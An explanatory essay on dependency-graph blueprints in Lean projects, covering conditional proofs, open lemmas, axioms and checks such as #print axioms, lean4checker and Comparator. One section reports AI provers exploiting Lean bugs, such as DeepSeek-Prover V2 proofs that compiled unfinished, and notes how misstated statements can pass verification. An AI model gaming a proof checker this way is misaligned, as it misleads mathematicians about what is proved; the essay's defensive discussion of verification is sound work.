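One of the tasks was to prove the final theorem. Most of its prerequisites were still unproved, but they had been stated, so Tao thought somebody could already derive the theorem from them. Sébastien Gouëzel claimed the task. He needed a subspace half the size of a given one, and first expected this to require some awkward linear algebra. He then noticed that he could instead use a more general fact about subgroups that was already in Mathlib.

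Volunteers could also stop partway. Kyle Miller reduced one task to an identity between two quantities, which went back on the list for somebody else to prove. Shreyas Srinivas, who thought he was probably the least experienced person there, took a lemma one evening and gave it up about an hour and a half later because it was well past his bedtime, and Gouëzel proved that one too.

As people finished tasks, Tao made more. He split one section into six pieces that he thought might suit beginners. Four applied earlier lemmas to a particular case, and two combined the resulting inequalities. He found it strange to be rushing to keep the blueprint, the task list and the stubs up to date while not writing any code himself.

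Two of the 22 tasks were on the list because somebody had wrongly marked them as done. The blueprint showed conditional independence as defined and a lemma about it as proved, but the definition was missing and the lemma had no valid proof. (Two random quantities are conditionally independent given a third if they are independent once you fix the value of the third.) These false marks delayed other tasks, because volunteers had no reason to work on something that looked finished. Tao supplied both the definition and the proof within two days. The mistake couldn't have led to a false claim that the main theorem was complete, as long as the team checked the Lean proof for `sorry` and didn't rely on the colours.

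#### How far along was it?

On 20 November, a week into the project, Commelin looked at the graph and asked whether the work was about 50 percent done. Dillies replied that the graph was a bit inflated towards the start, where every small lemma about entropy (a measure of uncertainty used throughout the proof) had its own node. Tao pointed out that many of the later theorems mostly combined those lemmas, so they might go quickly. The project finished on 5 December, so Commelin had asked about a third of the way through its 22 days.

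Counting nodes gives a poor estimate of the remaining work because some nodes take minutes and others take days. Commelin and Topaz suggested weighting every `sorry` by difficulty, so that a project could add up the remaining weights. But someone would have to estimate the weights in advance, and Tao's experience suggests this is hard. He wrote in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023) that the most interesting mathematics was relatively straightforward to formalize, while the "obvious" technical steps took longest. Basic facts about independent random variables caused trouble right at the end.

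#### Who did the work

Roughly thirty people took part, and Plus reports that some were computer scientists or people who enjoy puzzles. Tao estimated that he wrote about 5 percent of the code. He spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating other people. The "decoupling" he had praised let people contribute without understanding the whole proof or even working in roughly the same field.

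Rémy Degenne, for example, contributed more than 5,000 lines, and he thought none of them related to the main part of the paper. They all concerned the facts about entropy that the paper recalls in an appendix.

Whether an outsider could formalize a single lemma without knowing the context depended on how carefully Tao had written the blueprint. Floris van Doorn, one of the contributors, said it is not easy to write a proof in that much detail, but that Tao's blueprint made formalizing a lemma fairly easy, at least for a Lean expert. Tao came to think of a blueprint as a kind of pseudocode for Lean that people compile by hand. Learning to write this way takes some effort, because the author has to be more pedantic about details and dependencies, but he thought it much easier than learning to write Lean.

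Tao (2023) also observed that Lean experts can improve technical parts of the code without knowing the mathematics, and that two people from very different backgrounds can discuss one precisely stated step. In another post that month, Tao (2023) suggested that a large project should have separate groups for the blueprint, the formalization and overall coordination, and perhaps a fourth to write custom automation. Contributors to his own project repeatedly had to prove that certain quantities were finite, until Heather Macbeth wrote a command that did it automatically.

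#### What still needed a person to review it

In the same post, Tao wrote that when a volunteer replaces a `sorry` with a proof, the project can leave most of the review to automatic checks that compile the code and report errors, but a person has to review blueprint edits much more carefully. This difference matters for anyone who wants to accept work from strangers or AI systems.

The formalization turned up only very minor typos in the original paper. The blueprint had more mistakes. It sometimes left out standard assumptions or didn't describe the dependencies quite correctly. All of these were easy to fix.

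The automatic checks also protected contributors from each other's mistakes. Degenne pointed out that without them, someone could make a change that looked fine in one file and not realize it had broken ten others. Tao had administrator privileges that let him skip the checks, and he admitted that he had broken the project's code several times by doing so.

### Buzzard's Fermat project

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and he and Richard Taylor completed it over the next two years. Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, has a five-year, £1 million grant from the EPSRC, a British research council, to formalize a more modern proof that follows ideas of Taylor, Chandrashekhar Khare and others.

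SPP2026's *Formalizations in LEAN* explains that his goal was to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to major results from the 1980s. The project could then assume those results without proving them and concentrate on how the later mathematics leads from them to the theorem.

If authors enter the older results as nodes that are stated but not proved, Fermat's Last Theorem can turn green when the project reaches its goal, but not dark green. Authors could instead follow the example of the Kepler team's conditional theorem and make the older results explicit assumptions of the final theorem. The final theorem could then be fully proved because it would claim less. Either approach is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the colour of the last node could easily misjudge what the project has achieved.

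#### Learning from the Freiman–Ruzsa project

Buzzard followed Tao's project closely because he was about to start his own. In November 2023, he wrote on Mastodon as xenaproject (2023) that he had learned from it a powerful way to use Massot's software. Tao broke difficult proofs into simple lemmas that appeared as blue nodes, and volunteers seemed to finish most of them in one or a few sessions. Buzzard thought this would work very well for a week-long workshop where PhD students formalize some of the theory that the Fermat proof needs.

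Tao expected a project of that size to need different tools. He had updated his task lists by hand, but for Fermat he imagined an automated system, connected to the blueprint, in which registered users could claim tasks and report them finished, perhaps with a moderator's approval. He had also written the Freiman–Ruzsa blueprint before most of the Lean code, largely by following the paper. In a larger project, the blueprint and code would have to be developed together, and a large group of mathematicians would have to write the blueprint.

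The mathematics is also much harder to build from what Mathlib already contains. When somebody suggested that formalization was catching up with research, Buzzard (xenaproject, 2023) replied that this was true only of combinatorics. He thought that even stating the main theorems of two colleagues' recent number theory papers in Lean would be an extremely long project. Elsewhere, he explained that a new paper in combinatorics may need little earlier theory, while one in number theory can depend on thousands of pages of it. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state, but many of the results used to prove it are not, and volunteers can't begin on small lemmas until somebody has written the definitions those lemmas mention.

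#### What remains to be done

In early September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of its AI agents had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks. Buzzard responded in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that it would be naive to think he had no work left. He had promised the EPSRC that he would reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. The AI-written proof went further than that, but he had also promised two other things.

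One promise was to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and this work continues. The other, which Buzzard thinks may matter most, was a "dynamic document" that lets people explore the modern proof. The AI agents formalized an older version of the argument, from a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. Buzzard guesses that Anthropic is unlikely to write a guide to the modern version, because the company will feel its job is done. If he is right, his blueprint could still be useful to readers, even if nobody needed it any longer to assign proofs to contributors.

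### Did the graphs make the work faster?

Nobody has compared any of these projects with a similar one run without a graph. The projects also differ in too many ways for us to learn much by comparing their speeds. The Liquid Tensor Experiment took 19 months and the Freiman–Ruzsa project took 22 days, but the Freiman–Ruzsa project had a shorter proof and had to build far less missing background.

The project also had unusually many volunteers. By 28 November Tao had more helpers than tasks, and when he thought of one more small job, Kim Morrison finished it in 46 minutes. Tao was encouraged that he could lead the project while writing so little Lean, but Commelin cautioned that Tao had received so much help because the project was high-profile. Dillies thought the Lean community's many experts in probability had been essential.

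The project's later history supports Commelin's caution. Tao began a third phase in May 2024, with a blueprint of 46 definitions, lemmas and theorems for extending the result to groups in which adding m copies of any element gives zero (*New PFR bounds, outstanding tasks V1*, 2024). He restarted the phase that November, when *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0* (2024) listed about 46 blue nodes still to fill. By May 2025, Gouëzel's work had helped the project reach a second goal, a better exponent in the original theorem, but the extension was only about half finished, with 18 `sorry`s left (*Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0*, 2025). The leader, the software and the method of listing tasks were the same as in 2023, so they can't be enough on their own to make a project fast.

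Even in the original Freiman–Ruzsa project, the graph's contribution is hard to separate from everything else that helped. Tao and Buzzard both praised the task lists, which Tao wrote by hand. He could have posted similar lists without a graph, although he would still have needed to know which lemmas were ready.

The closest thing to a comparison of work with and without a graph comes from AI agents. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, reports that early attempts at the AI-written Fermat proof failed because agents lost track of the work and duplicated it without a shared dependency graph and a way to coordinate. But the platform that gave them a graph also gave them a search tool for existing results and faster compilation, so the graph may not have made the difference.

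## What does a proved node establish while others are still open?

When Lean accepts a proof that uses an open lemma, it has checked that the conclusion follows from the lemma, but not that the lemma is true. The earlier example `add_swap_five` is in this position, because its proof applies `add_swap`, which has only a `sorry`. Written as a theorem of its own, what Lean has checked is this:

```lean
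theorem add_swap_five_if (h : ∀ a b : Nat, a + b = b + a) (a : Nat) :
    a + 5 = 5 + a := h a 5
```

The assumption `h` replaces the open lemma (∀ means "for all"), so the proof of this theorem has no gap. Any open lemma can be replaced this way, because later proofs can use only its statement, which the assumption also provides. A node that is proved but not fully proved therefore establishes a conditional theorem, in which the node's statement follows from its unproved prerequisites.

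Conditional theorems can be chained. In the blueprint for the irrationality of √2, Square follows from Product. If someone then derives Root two from Square, Root two also follows from Product, and a proof of Product removes the condition from both Square and Root two.

This only works if the chain has no loops. If one person proved A from B and another proved B from A, both nodes would have complete proofs and neither would be established. Lean rules this out within a project because a declaration can use only earlier ones. A platform that checks each piece separately needs an extra test. Prove2Me, where Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, checks each theorem against the statements of the results it uses. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, an agent explains that this is why the planned recheck of the whole proof included a test for loops.

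### A valid argument for a false theorem

Suppose someone adapts the irrationality proof from √2 to √4 by replacing "even" with "divisible by 4". The key lemma becomes "if n² is divisible by 4, then n is divisible by 4". Take a fraction a/b in lowest terms with a² = 4b². Then a² is divisible by 4, so by the lemma a is too, and we can write a = 4c. Substituting gives b² = 4c², so b is also divisible by 4, which contradicts a/b being in lowest terms. It follows that no fraction has square 4.

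Every step is valid, and Lean would accept this proof of the theorem while the lemma was open. But the theorem is false, because 2 has square 4. The mistake is in the lemma, which fails for n = 2. On the graph, the theorem would have the ordinary green background of a proved node, just as it would if the lemma were true but not yet proved.

A theorem whose proof uses a false lemma may still be true, because there may be another proof. So Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, rightly says that if one link in a proof breaks, everything after it "might turn out to be false". But people lose their reason for believing the theorem. They may not notice for some time, because a false lemma often makes the theorems that depend on it easier to prove.

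### Which proofs need rechecking?

A change to a statement can affect only its dependents, which for Product are Square, Root two and Root eight. Lowest terms can't be affected because it doesn't rely on Product. How many of the dependents need new work depends on what happens to the open lemma.

If somebody proves the lemma as stated, the proofs that depend on it don't need to change. Lean may recompile the files, but the statement those proofs use is the same. Some nodes may become fully proved.

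The lemma may instead be false but have a weaker replacement that is good enough. Suppose the author had written Product as "if m × n is even, then m and n are both even". This is false, since 2 × 3 is even but 3 is odd. The weaker claim that at least one of m and n is even is true, and it is enough for Square, where both factors are n. The proof of Square used the old lemma directly, so somebody has to adjust and recheck it. The statement of Square stays the same, so Root two and Root eight need no work. If Square's statement had needed weakening too, the proof of Root two would have needed rechecking next, and so on up the graph until a layer of statements needed no change.

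This kind of repair can be quick. On the ninth day of Anthropic's run, its agents found that a statement was false as written. Within three hours, they had corrected it and proved the whole branch above it.

In the worst case, no true lemma can replace the bad one. This happens in the √4 argument because the theorem itself is false. If the theorem is true, somebody must find a proof that doesn't directly use the bad lemma. If nobody can reprove a node, the nodes that use it have the same problem, which can spread to every dependent.

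Whether a false lemma can be repaired depends on how other proofs use it. The Jacobian conjecture said that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a determinant computed from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, disproved it with the help of an AI model in 2026, and several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Any theorem whose only proof assumed the full conjecture is now unproved. But the conjecture holds in two dimensions for polynomials up to degree 100, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains. A proof that needed only those cases could use this narrower result instead.

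Changing a definition needs more care than changing a lemma. A new version of a lemma can break the proofs that use it, but it doesn't change the statements being proved. Changing a definition alters the meaning of every statement that mentions it, even if all the proofs still compile, so people have to reread those statements as well.

### Open lemmas, axioms and cited results

A project that wants to use an unproved result doesn't have to write `sorry`. It can declare the result as an axiom:

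```lean
axiom add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a
```

The kernel accepts proofs that use this axiom just as it accepts proofs that use the open lemma, and a false axiom undermines those proofs as much as a false lemma would. Lean prints a warning for a `sorry`, but `#print axioms` reports only `sorryAx` and doesn't name the lemmas that contain the gaps. The command does list a declared axiom by name, but Lean prints no warning for it, so readers who don't run the command are more likely to miss an axiom than an open lemma. An explicit assumption like `h` is the hardest to miss because it is part of the theorem's statement.

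A result cited from the literature has a proof on paper and has often been used for decades, but Lean has no access to that evidence. To use the result in Lean, a project must enter it as an open lemma, an axiom or an assumption, which Lean treats the same way as a new conjecture.

Buzzard's Fermat blueprint shows that this can hide a large difference between nodes. According to *First Reductions Of The Problem*, a version of its opening chapter, the argument builds a curve from a supposed counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Two deep theorems, one by Barry Mazur and one by Wiles, then show that an object attached to the curve is both reducible and irreducible, which is impossible. Both theorems are blue nodes in the first graph, although Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, describes them as "of two completely different natures". The project has to prove Wiles's theorem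 but plans to assume Mazur's, which dates from 1978.

Buzzard set out only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, so his project can be finished even if the node for Mazur's result stays open forever. The node's colour doesn't show that the project can leave it open.

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion in the Lean chat, Rute (2025) accepts that an axiom can stand for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but he thinks every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". This seems a sensible rule of thumb for claims from strangers, but it is too crude for comparing axioms. Assuming Mazur's theorem requires much less trust than assuming a lemma that someone recently invented to make a proof work.

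### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a theorem is proved except for some open nodes, and each has a 95 percent chance of being true as stated, independently of the others. With five open nodes, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. With twenty, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. For all twenty to have a 95 percent chance of being true together, each would need a chance of about 99.7 percent.

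These numbers are only an illustration, and the 95 percent is made up. They give the chance that the planned proof works without repair. The theorem is at least as likely to be true, since it can be true even if one of the lemmas is false.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Without it, the 95 percent figure only puts limits on the answer:

| Open nodes | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
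|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 95% |

The value is highest if the lemmas are either all true or all false, and lowest if no two of them can be false at once, because then their 5 percent risks of being false add up.

Real lemmas probably tend to fail together. If several of them use the same faulty definition, one mistake can make them all false. A lemma that is a special case of another adds no risk of its own. The same person may also have checked many of them and repeated the same mistake.

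AI reviewers can repeat mistakes too. On the last day of Anthropic's run, an agent checking one of its own statements cancelled a map from the wrong side of an equation, which is like concluding that x = y because x² = y². It noticed and redid the argument. Less than three hours later, after another agent objected, an agent rechecked a lemma it had already approved. The lemma was false, and the agent had approved it by making the same kind of mistake. Two cases are too few to show how strongly such errors are linked, but they are a reason not to multiply the probabilities as if the reviews were independent.

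For a real project, it would be more useful to ask which open nodes are most doubtful and how many dependents each has. A doubtful lemma near the bottom of the graph deserves attention before people build much on it.

### Why the number of green nodes says little about progress

In the √4 example, every node except one could be green, and the remaining node would be impossible to prove. More generally, a theorem needs all its prerequisites, so a project can be 99 percent green and still depend on an unproved lemma that is the hardest of all.

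By the sixth day of Anthropic's run on Fermat's Last Theorem, its agents had proved more than 10,000 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511. But two of the deepest parts, Ribet's level-lowering theorem and the modularity lifting step, stayed open until the end of the proof, at about 10 pm on the eleventh day. Once the agents had proved the last open statement beneath them, both parts and Fermat's Last Theorem closed within seconds of each other.

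The count can also change for reasons unrelated to progress. Anthropic's running total fell on the seventh day because the agents had rearranged the dependency tree, so some theorems they had proved were no longer in it. Splitting one proved lemma into five would raise the total without proving anything new.

Weighting nodes by difficulty, as Commelin and Topaz suggested, might not have helped here, because the agents' estimates could be far off. They estimated that one step would take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. They estimated days for another lemma, but its proof turned out to need Ribet's theorem, which they had estimated would take months.

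Some finished work isn't needed to reach the goal. Buzzard spent most of 2025 on a project to prove that a certain space of automorphic forms, functions with a great deal of symmetry, is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians knew this in the 1960s, so he didn't logically need to prove it to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s. He did it because he wanted some of the key objects in the proof to be in Mathlib.

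### The error in the divided-powers literature

In December 2024, work on the Fermat project turned up a mistake in an almost 60-year-old proof. Wheeler (2024) quotes a summary of the *New Scientist* report in a mailing-list post, *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*. According to the summary, Antoine Chambert-Loir found the error while translating the mathematics into Lean, and it was quickly fixed. A reply links to Buzzard's account, posted on his blog on 11 December.

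The mistake concerned divided powers, which are a substitute for the expressions xⁿ/n! where division by n! may be impossible. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) explains that one reason for wanting them is that the integral of Tⁿ is Tⁿ⁺¹/(n+1), and such denominators cause trouble in algebraic versions of calculus. Divided powers are maps γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on that obey the same rules as xⁿ/n!. For example, γ₂(x) × γ₃(x) = 10γ₅(x), because x²/2! times x³/3! is 10x⁵/5!.

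Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, describe the mistake in detail. In 1965 Norbert Roby set out to show that a certain algebra always has divided powers. He built it from a module M, which is like a vector space except that its scalars come from a ring R. Call the algebra Γ_R(M). At one point he needed to replace R by another ring S, an operation written S ⊗_R. The correct rule, which he had proved in 1963, is

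S ⊗_R Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗_R M).

In other words, you can build the algebra and then change the scalars, or change the scalars of M and then build the algebra, and the results match. In Lemma 8 of the 1965 paper, Roby misquoted the rule as

S ⊗_R Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M).

A small example shows that this is false. Let R be the real numbers, and let S and M both be the complex numbers. The left side then amounts to polynomials in two variables with complex coefficients, because a complex number has two real coordinates. The right side has only one variable.

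The formalizers could work around the mistake and keep the theorem because other proofs existed. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched a sound argument along the same lines in an appendix to their 1978 notes, and Roby himself had published another proof in 1968.

A great deal of mathematics depends on this theorem. Berthelot used divided powers to develop crystalline cohomology, which, together with later theories, is one of the tools in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Wiles and his collaborators. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández note that specialists usually treat these constructions as black boxes. This helps explain how a wrong proof could go unnoticed, but it also kept the repair small, because work that used only the theorem's statement needed no changes once there was a correct proof. If the theorem had been false, mathematicians would have had to recheck all of that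 work to see what could be saved.

A blueprint node for Roby's theorem would have looked the same before and after Chambert-Loir found the mistake, since the theorem had no finished Lean proof at either time. The discovery changed what people knew about the paper proof, which the graph doesn't record.

The Lean repair takes about 900 lines and reduces the problem to a case where division is possible. It starts with a ring of polynomials with integer coefficients and enlarges it to a field that contains all fractions, where xⁿ/n! is defined. It then shows that the divided powers restrict to a smaller algebra over the polynomial ring, and transfers them to Γ_R(M).

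This proof replaces a false step with a valid one, but as of December 2025, Lean had checked the theorem only on the assumption that a basis of a free module gives a basis of its divided power algebra. The restriction step needs this result, which Roby proved in a 1963 paper. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández used it as an axiom because they hadn't formalized its proof.

### Are partial results worth anything?

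A conditional proof may have little value to people who only want to know whether the theorem is true, until somebody proves the last open node. It makes progress only if its assumptions are easier to prove, easier to test or already better supported than the conclusion. Anyone can derive Fermat's Last Theorem from an open lemma that restates it, and the graph would show a proved theorem with one lemma still open. Buzzard's planned reduction meets the condition because mathematicians have proofs of the 1980s results and have worked with them for decades.

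The objection overlooks that a false lemma affects only the nodes that rely on it, not the nodes it relies on. A fully proved node stays fully proved even if the theorem at the top of the graph is false. Buzzard's finite-dimensionality theorem has no `sorry`, and he and his collaborators are moving its main definitions and results into Mathlib, where others can use them whatever happens to the rest of the Fermat project.

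A project can also lead to discoveries long before its last node is proved. The divided-powers error came to light years before Buzzard expected to complete his reduction. In the abstract for his talk *Formalizing Fermat* the following spring, Buzzard (2025) listed two unexpected consequences of the work so far: some new mathematics, and holes in some old mathematics.

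## What must be checked before a node counts as proved?

Anyone who wants to rely on a finished node needs to know whether its Lean proof is valid and whether its Lean statement means the same as the English sentence in the blueprint. Programs can check the proof almost completely. They can help check the statement, but a person still has to read it.

### Honest and malicious authors

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends different checks for honest and malicious authors. Honest authors are trying to write a valid proof, even if they make mistakes in it or in the programs that build it. Malicious authors write code to mislead the reader, exploit a bug or take over the reader's computer. The guide treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

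If developers train an AI system to produce whatever Lean accepts, it can learn to use a bug as readily as an argument, without intending to deceive anyone. In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean, were invalid because they relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that let an unfinished proof compile without the usual warning. Niels Voss described the case in the discussion Rute started about unsolved problems, and pointed out that `#print axioms` would have caught it.

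Timothy Chow added in the same discussion that adversaries differ greatly. A government promoting its own cryptography has almost unlimited resources, while an AI model may only be good at sounding persuasive and finding subtle bugs. People usually can't defend against every adversary, so he advised them to say which one their checks are meant to stop.

### From compiling to Comparator

The weakest check, and the everyday one, is whether Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside the theorem. A build without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. Either result means that the kernel has accepted the proof, given the definitions, theorems and axioms it uses. This check catches a `sorry` in the theorem's own proof. It also catches accidental bugs in tactics (the commands that build proofs), because the kernel checks what they build. It doesn't catch a `sorry` in another theorem that the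 proof relies on, so `add_swap_five` gets its ticks while `add_swap` is still unproved. The ticks correspond to "proved" in a blueprint.

`#print axioms` comes closer to showing that a node is fully proved, because it also reveals gaps in the results its proof depends on. The three standard axioms are `propext` (two statements that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (which lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one) and `Classical.choice`. Any other name in the list, apart from `sorryAx`, is an axiom that somebody has added.

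Another name to look for is `Lean.trustCompiler`, which appears when a proof relies on the result of running compiled code. This is often much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the reader must also trust Lean's compiler. Voss recalls that the AI company Harmonic used this shortcut in its Lean solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison checked the uses by hand and concluded that they were fine. The stronger checkers below can't test such proofs because they have no access to the compiler, so a project that wants those checks has to forbid the shortcut.

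Both of these checks depend on the Lean session that built the proof, and a contributor's code can interfere with that session. In 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote a program that produced a proof of a contradiction without `#print axioms` reporting anything wrong. Voss believes this inspired `lean4checker`, which reads the compiled files afterwards and rechecks the stored proofs with the kernel. The Lean Language Reference recommends running `lean4checker` automatically whenever a project changes. The tool's thorough mode rechecks everything, including imported libraries, while a faster mode skips chosen modules such as Mathlib and assumes they are correct.

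`lean4checker` relies on the compiled files having a valid format, and creating those files requires running the contributor's code. If that code compromises the computer, no later check on the same machine can be trusted.

Comparator deals with this problem. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, built it to support a series of AI mathematics competitions. It takes a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof. For the lemma Square from the √2 blueprint, the trusted file might contain this:

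```lean
theorem even_of_even_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n := sorry
```

A contributor sends a second file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator* compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result as plain data. It then checks that both files state the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

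The comparison includes every definition the statement relies on. Otherwise a contributor could copy Square word for word but supply a definition of `Even` that makes every number even.

Comparator can also run nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust. The result then depends on at least one of the two kernels being correct, rather than on Lean's kernel alone. Soundness bugs can make an invalid proof appear valid, and people found and fixed some in Lean as recently as 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported one of them in September. Anthropic reports that the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed both Comparator and nanoda.

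The check still assumes that the sandbox holds and that Lean's logic and Comparator's code are sound. It also assumes that nobody has compiled the contribution on the same machine beforehand, because the contribution's code could have changed the trusted file. Opening a proof in an editor compiles it, so reviewers who usually do that first would have to stop. Finally, the trusted file has to state the right theorem.

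The developers think Comparator should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as marketplaces for proofs and competitions with large prizes. A blueprint project is neither, and the axiom check alone would have exposed the DeepSeek proofs. But a project that accepts proofs from AI systems still has a good reason to use Comparator, which also prevents a contributor from changing the statement.

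### Checking a node above a gap

These tools work best on complete proofs, but many nodes in an active blueprint depend on open ones. For example, while Product is open, a Comparator check that permits only the three standard axioms would reject the proof of Square. Adding `sorryAx` to the permitted list wouldn't help, because Comparator would then also accept a gap in the proof of Square itself.

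The project could instead make the open lemma an assumption of the trusted statement, like `h` in `add_swap_five_if`:

```lean
theorem square_if
    (product : ∀ m n : ℕ, Odd m → Odd n → Odd (m * n))
    (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n := sorry
```

A valid proof of this conditional theorem can pass every check described above. If the contributor needs another open lemma, somebody has to add it to the trusted file, which gives project members a chance to decide whether the new assumption is reasonable.

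Definitions are harder to check. Comparator lets the trusted file leave a definition for the contributor to fill in. In an example from its documentation, the file asks for a proposition `ChallengeSolution` and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when `ChallengeSolution` is. The file's author wants the answer "true" or "false", but a contributor can instead define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. That proof is valid but doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. Lean therefore requires a further verifier, possibly a person, whenever a contributor supplies a definition.

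Any blueprint node for a definition carries the same risk. The Liquid Tensor team reduced this risk for Ext groups by listing the properties the missing construction had to have. A program can check that a new definition has the listed properties, but a mathematician has to judge whether those properties are enough to rule out wrong definitions.

### Does the statement say what was meant?

Suppose an AI system writes both the statement and the proof of Root two, the theorem that no fraction has square 2. It produces this statement:

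```lean
theorem root_two (a b : ℕ) : (a / b) ^ 2 ≠ 2
```

The error in this statement is easy to miss. `a` and `b` are natural numbers, and Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 7 / 5 is 1. The theorem therefore means only that no whole number has square 2, which is obvious because 1² is 1 and 2² is 4. A short proof would pass the kernel and use no unusual axioms. If someone copied the faulty statement into the trusted file, the proof would also pass Comparator.

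This kind of mistake is comparatively easy to find for a famous theorem. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement is one short sentence that people can check, leaving hundreds of pages of argument to the kernel. The essay also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

Most nodes in a blueprint aren't famous theorems. Chow thought that checking the Lean version of a "random" lemma from a preprint was considerably harder than checking that of a well-known conjecture. Even with a cooperative author, an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean lemma matches the one in the paper. A technical lemma may also use definitions that exist only in that project, and the referee has to read those too.

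#### The misstated lemma in Erdős problem 392

Zhu and colleagues report that LeanArchitect's arrows helped Tao notice a misstated lemma in his work on Erdős problem 392, which asks how few numbers, none larger than n², are needed to write n! as a product. Lean had accepted an AI system's proof of the lemma, even though the proof used none of the lemmas around it. If the `\uses` commands had been typed by hand, the graph would have shown what the author expected the proof to need, and the lemma could have looked properly connected.

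The false version of Root two would look odd for the same reason. The planned proof uses Square and the lemma about lowest terms, but the proof about whole numbers uses neither, so both arrows would disappear once the program read the code. When a proof doesn't need the lemmas the author thought essential, the Lean statement may be easier to prove than the intended one, for example because its conclusion is weaker or its assumptions contradict each other.

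An arrow can also be missing when nothing is wrong. Mathlib has a theorem that a power of a whole number is even exactly when the number is even and the exponent isn't zero. Anyone who knows it can prove Square in one line without Product, and the arrow from Product would then disappear even though the statement of Square is correct. Something similar happened in the Freiman–Ruzsa project when Gouëzel replaced some planned linear algebra with a more general fact from Mathlib. AI systems with good search tools will probably find many such shortcuts, so a project that treated every missing arrow as an error would reject good proofs.

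The expected arrows also don't guarantee a correct statement. If Root two covered only positive fractions, its proof could still use all the planned lemmas, but the Lean statement would be weaker than the English one. The missing arrow in the Erdős project is one reported success, and it doesn't show how many wrong statements such a check would miss. Still, the check takes no extra work once the arrows come from the code, and it directs a reader to a few statements out of perhaps hundreds.

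### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 the Lean community had to apply these checks to a proof that nobody could read. On the 20th, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained this statement:

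```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis says that if s is a zero of the zeta function, other than 1 and the known zeros at negative even numbers, then its real part is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but a Lean function needs a value everywhere.

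A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind it, which includes a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would be unlikely to support so much known mathematics. More directly, Mathlib has proofs that its function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties.

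#### What the community checked

On 12 November, eight days before the release, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* summarizes them as whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement on 21 November, certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the joint statement in full.

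The question about the statement was unusually easy to answer because experts had reviewed the Mathlib version before Alpöge released his proof. Nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Eleven months earlier, in Rute's discussion, Elliot Glazer had remarked that people had thoroughly scrutinized this definition, and imagined a website where anyone could paste in a supposed proof of it and learn whether it worked.

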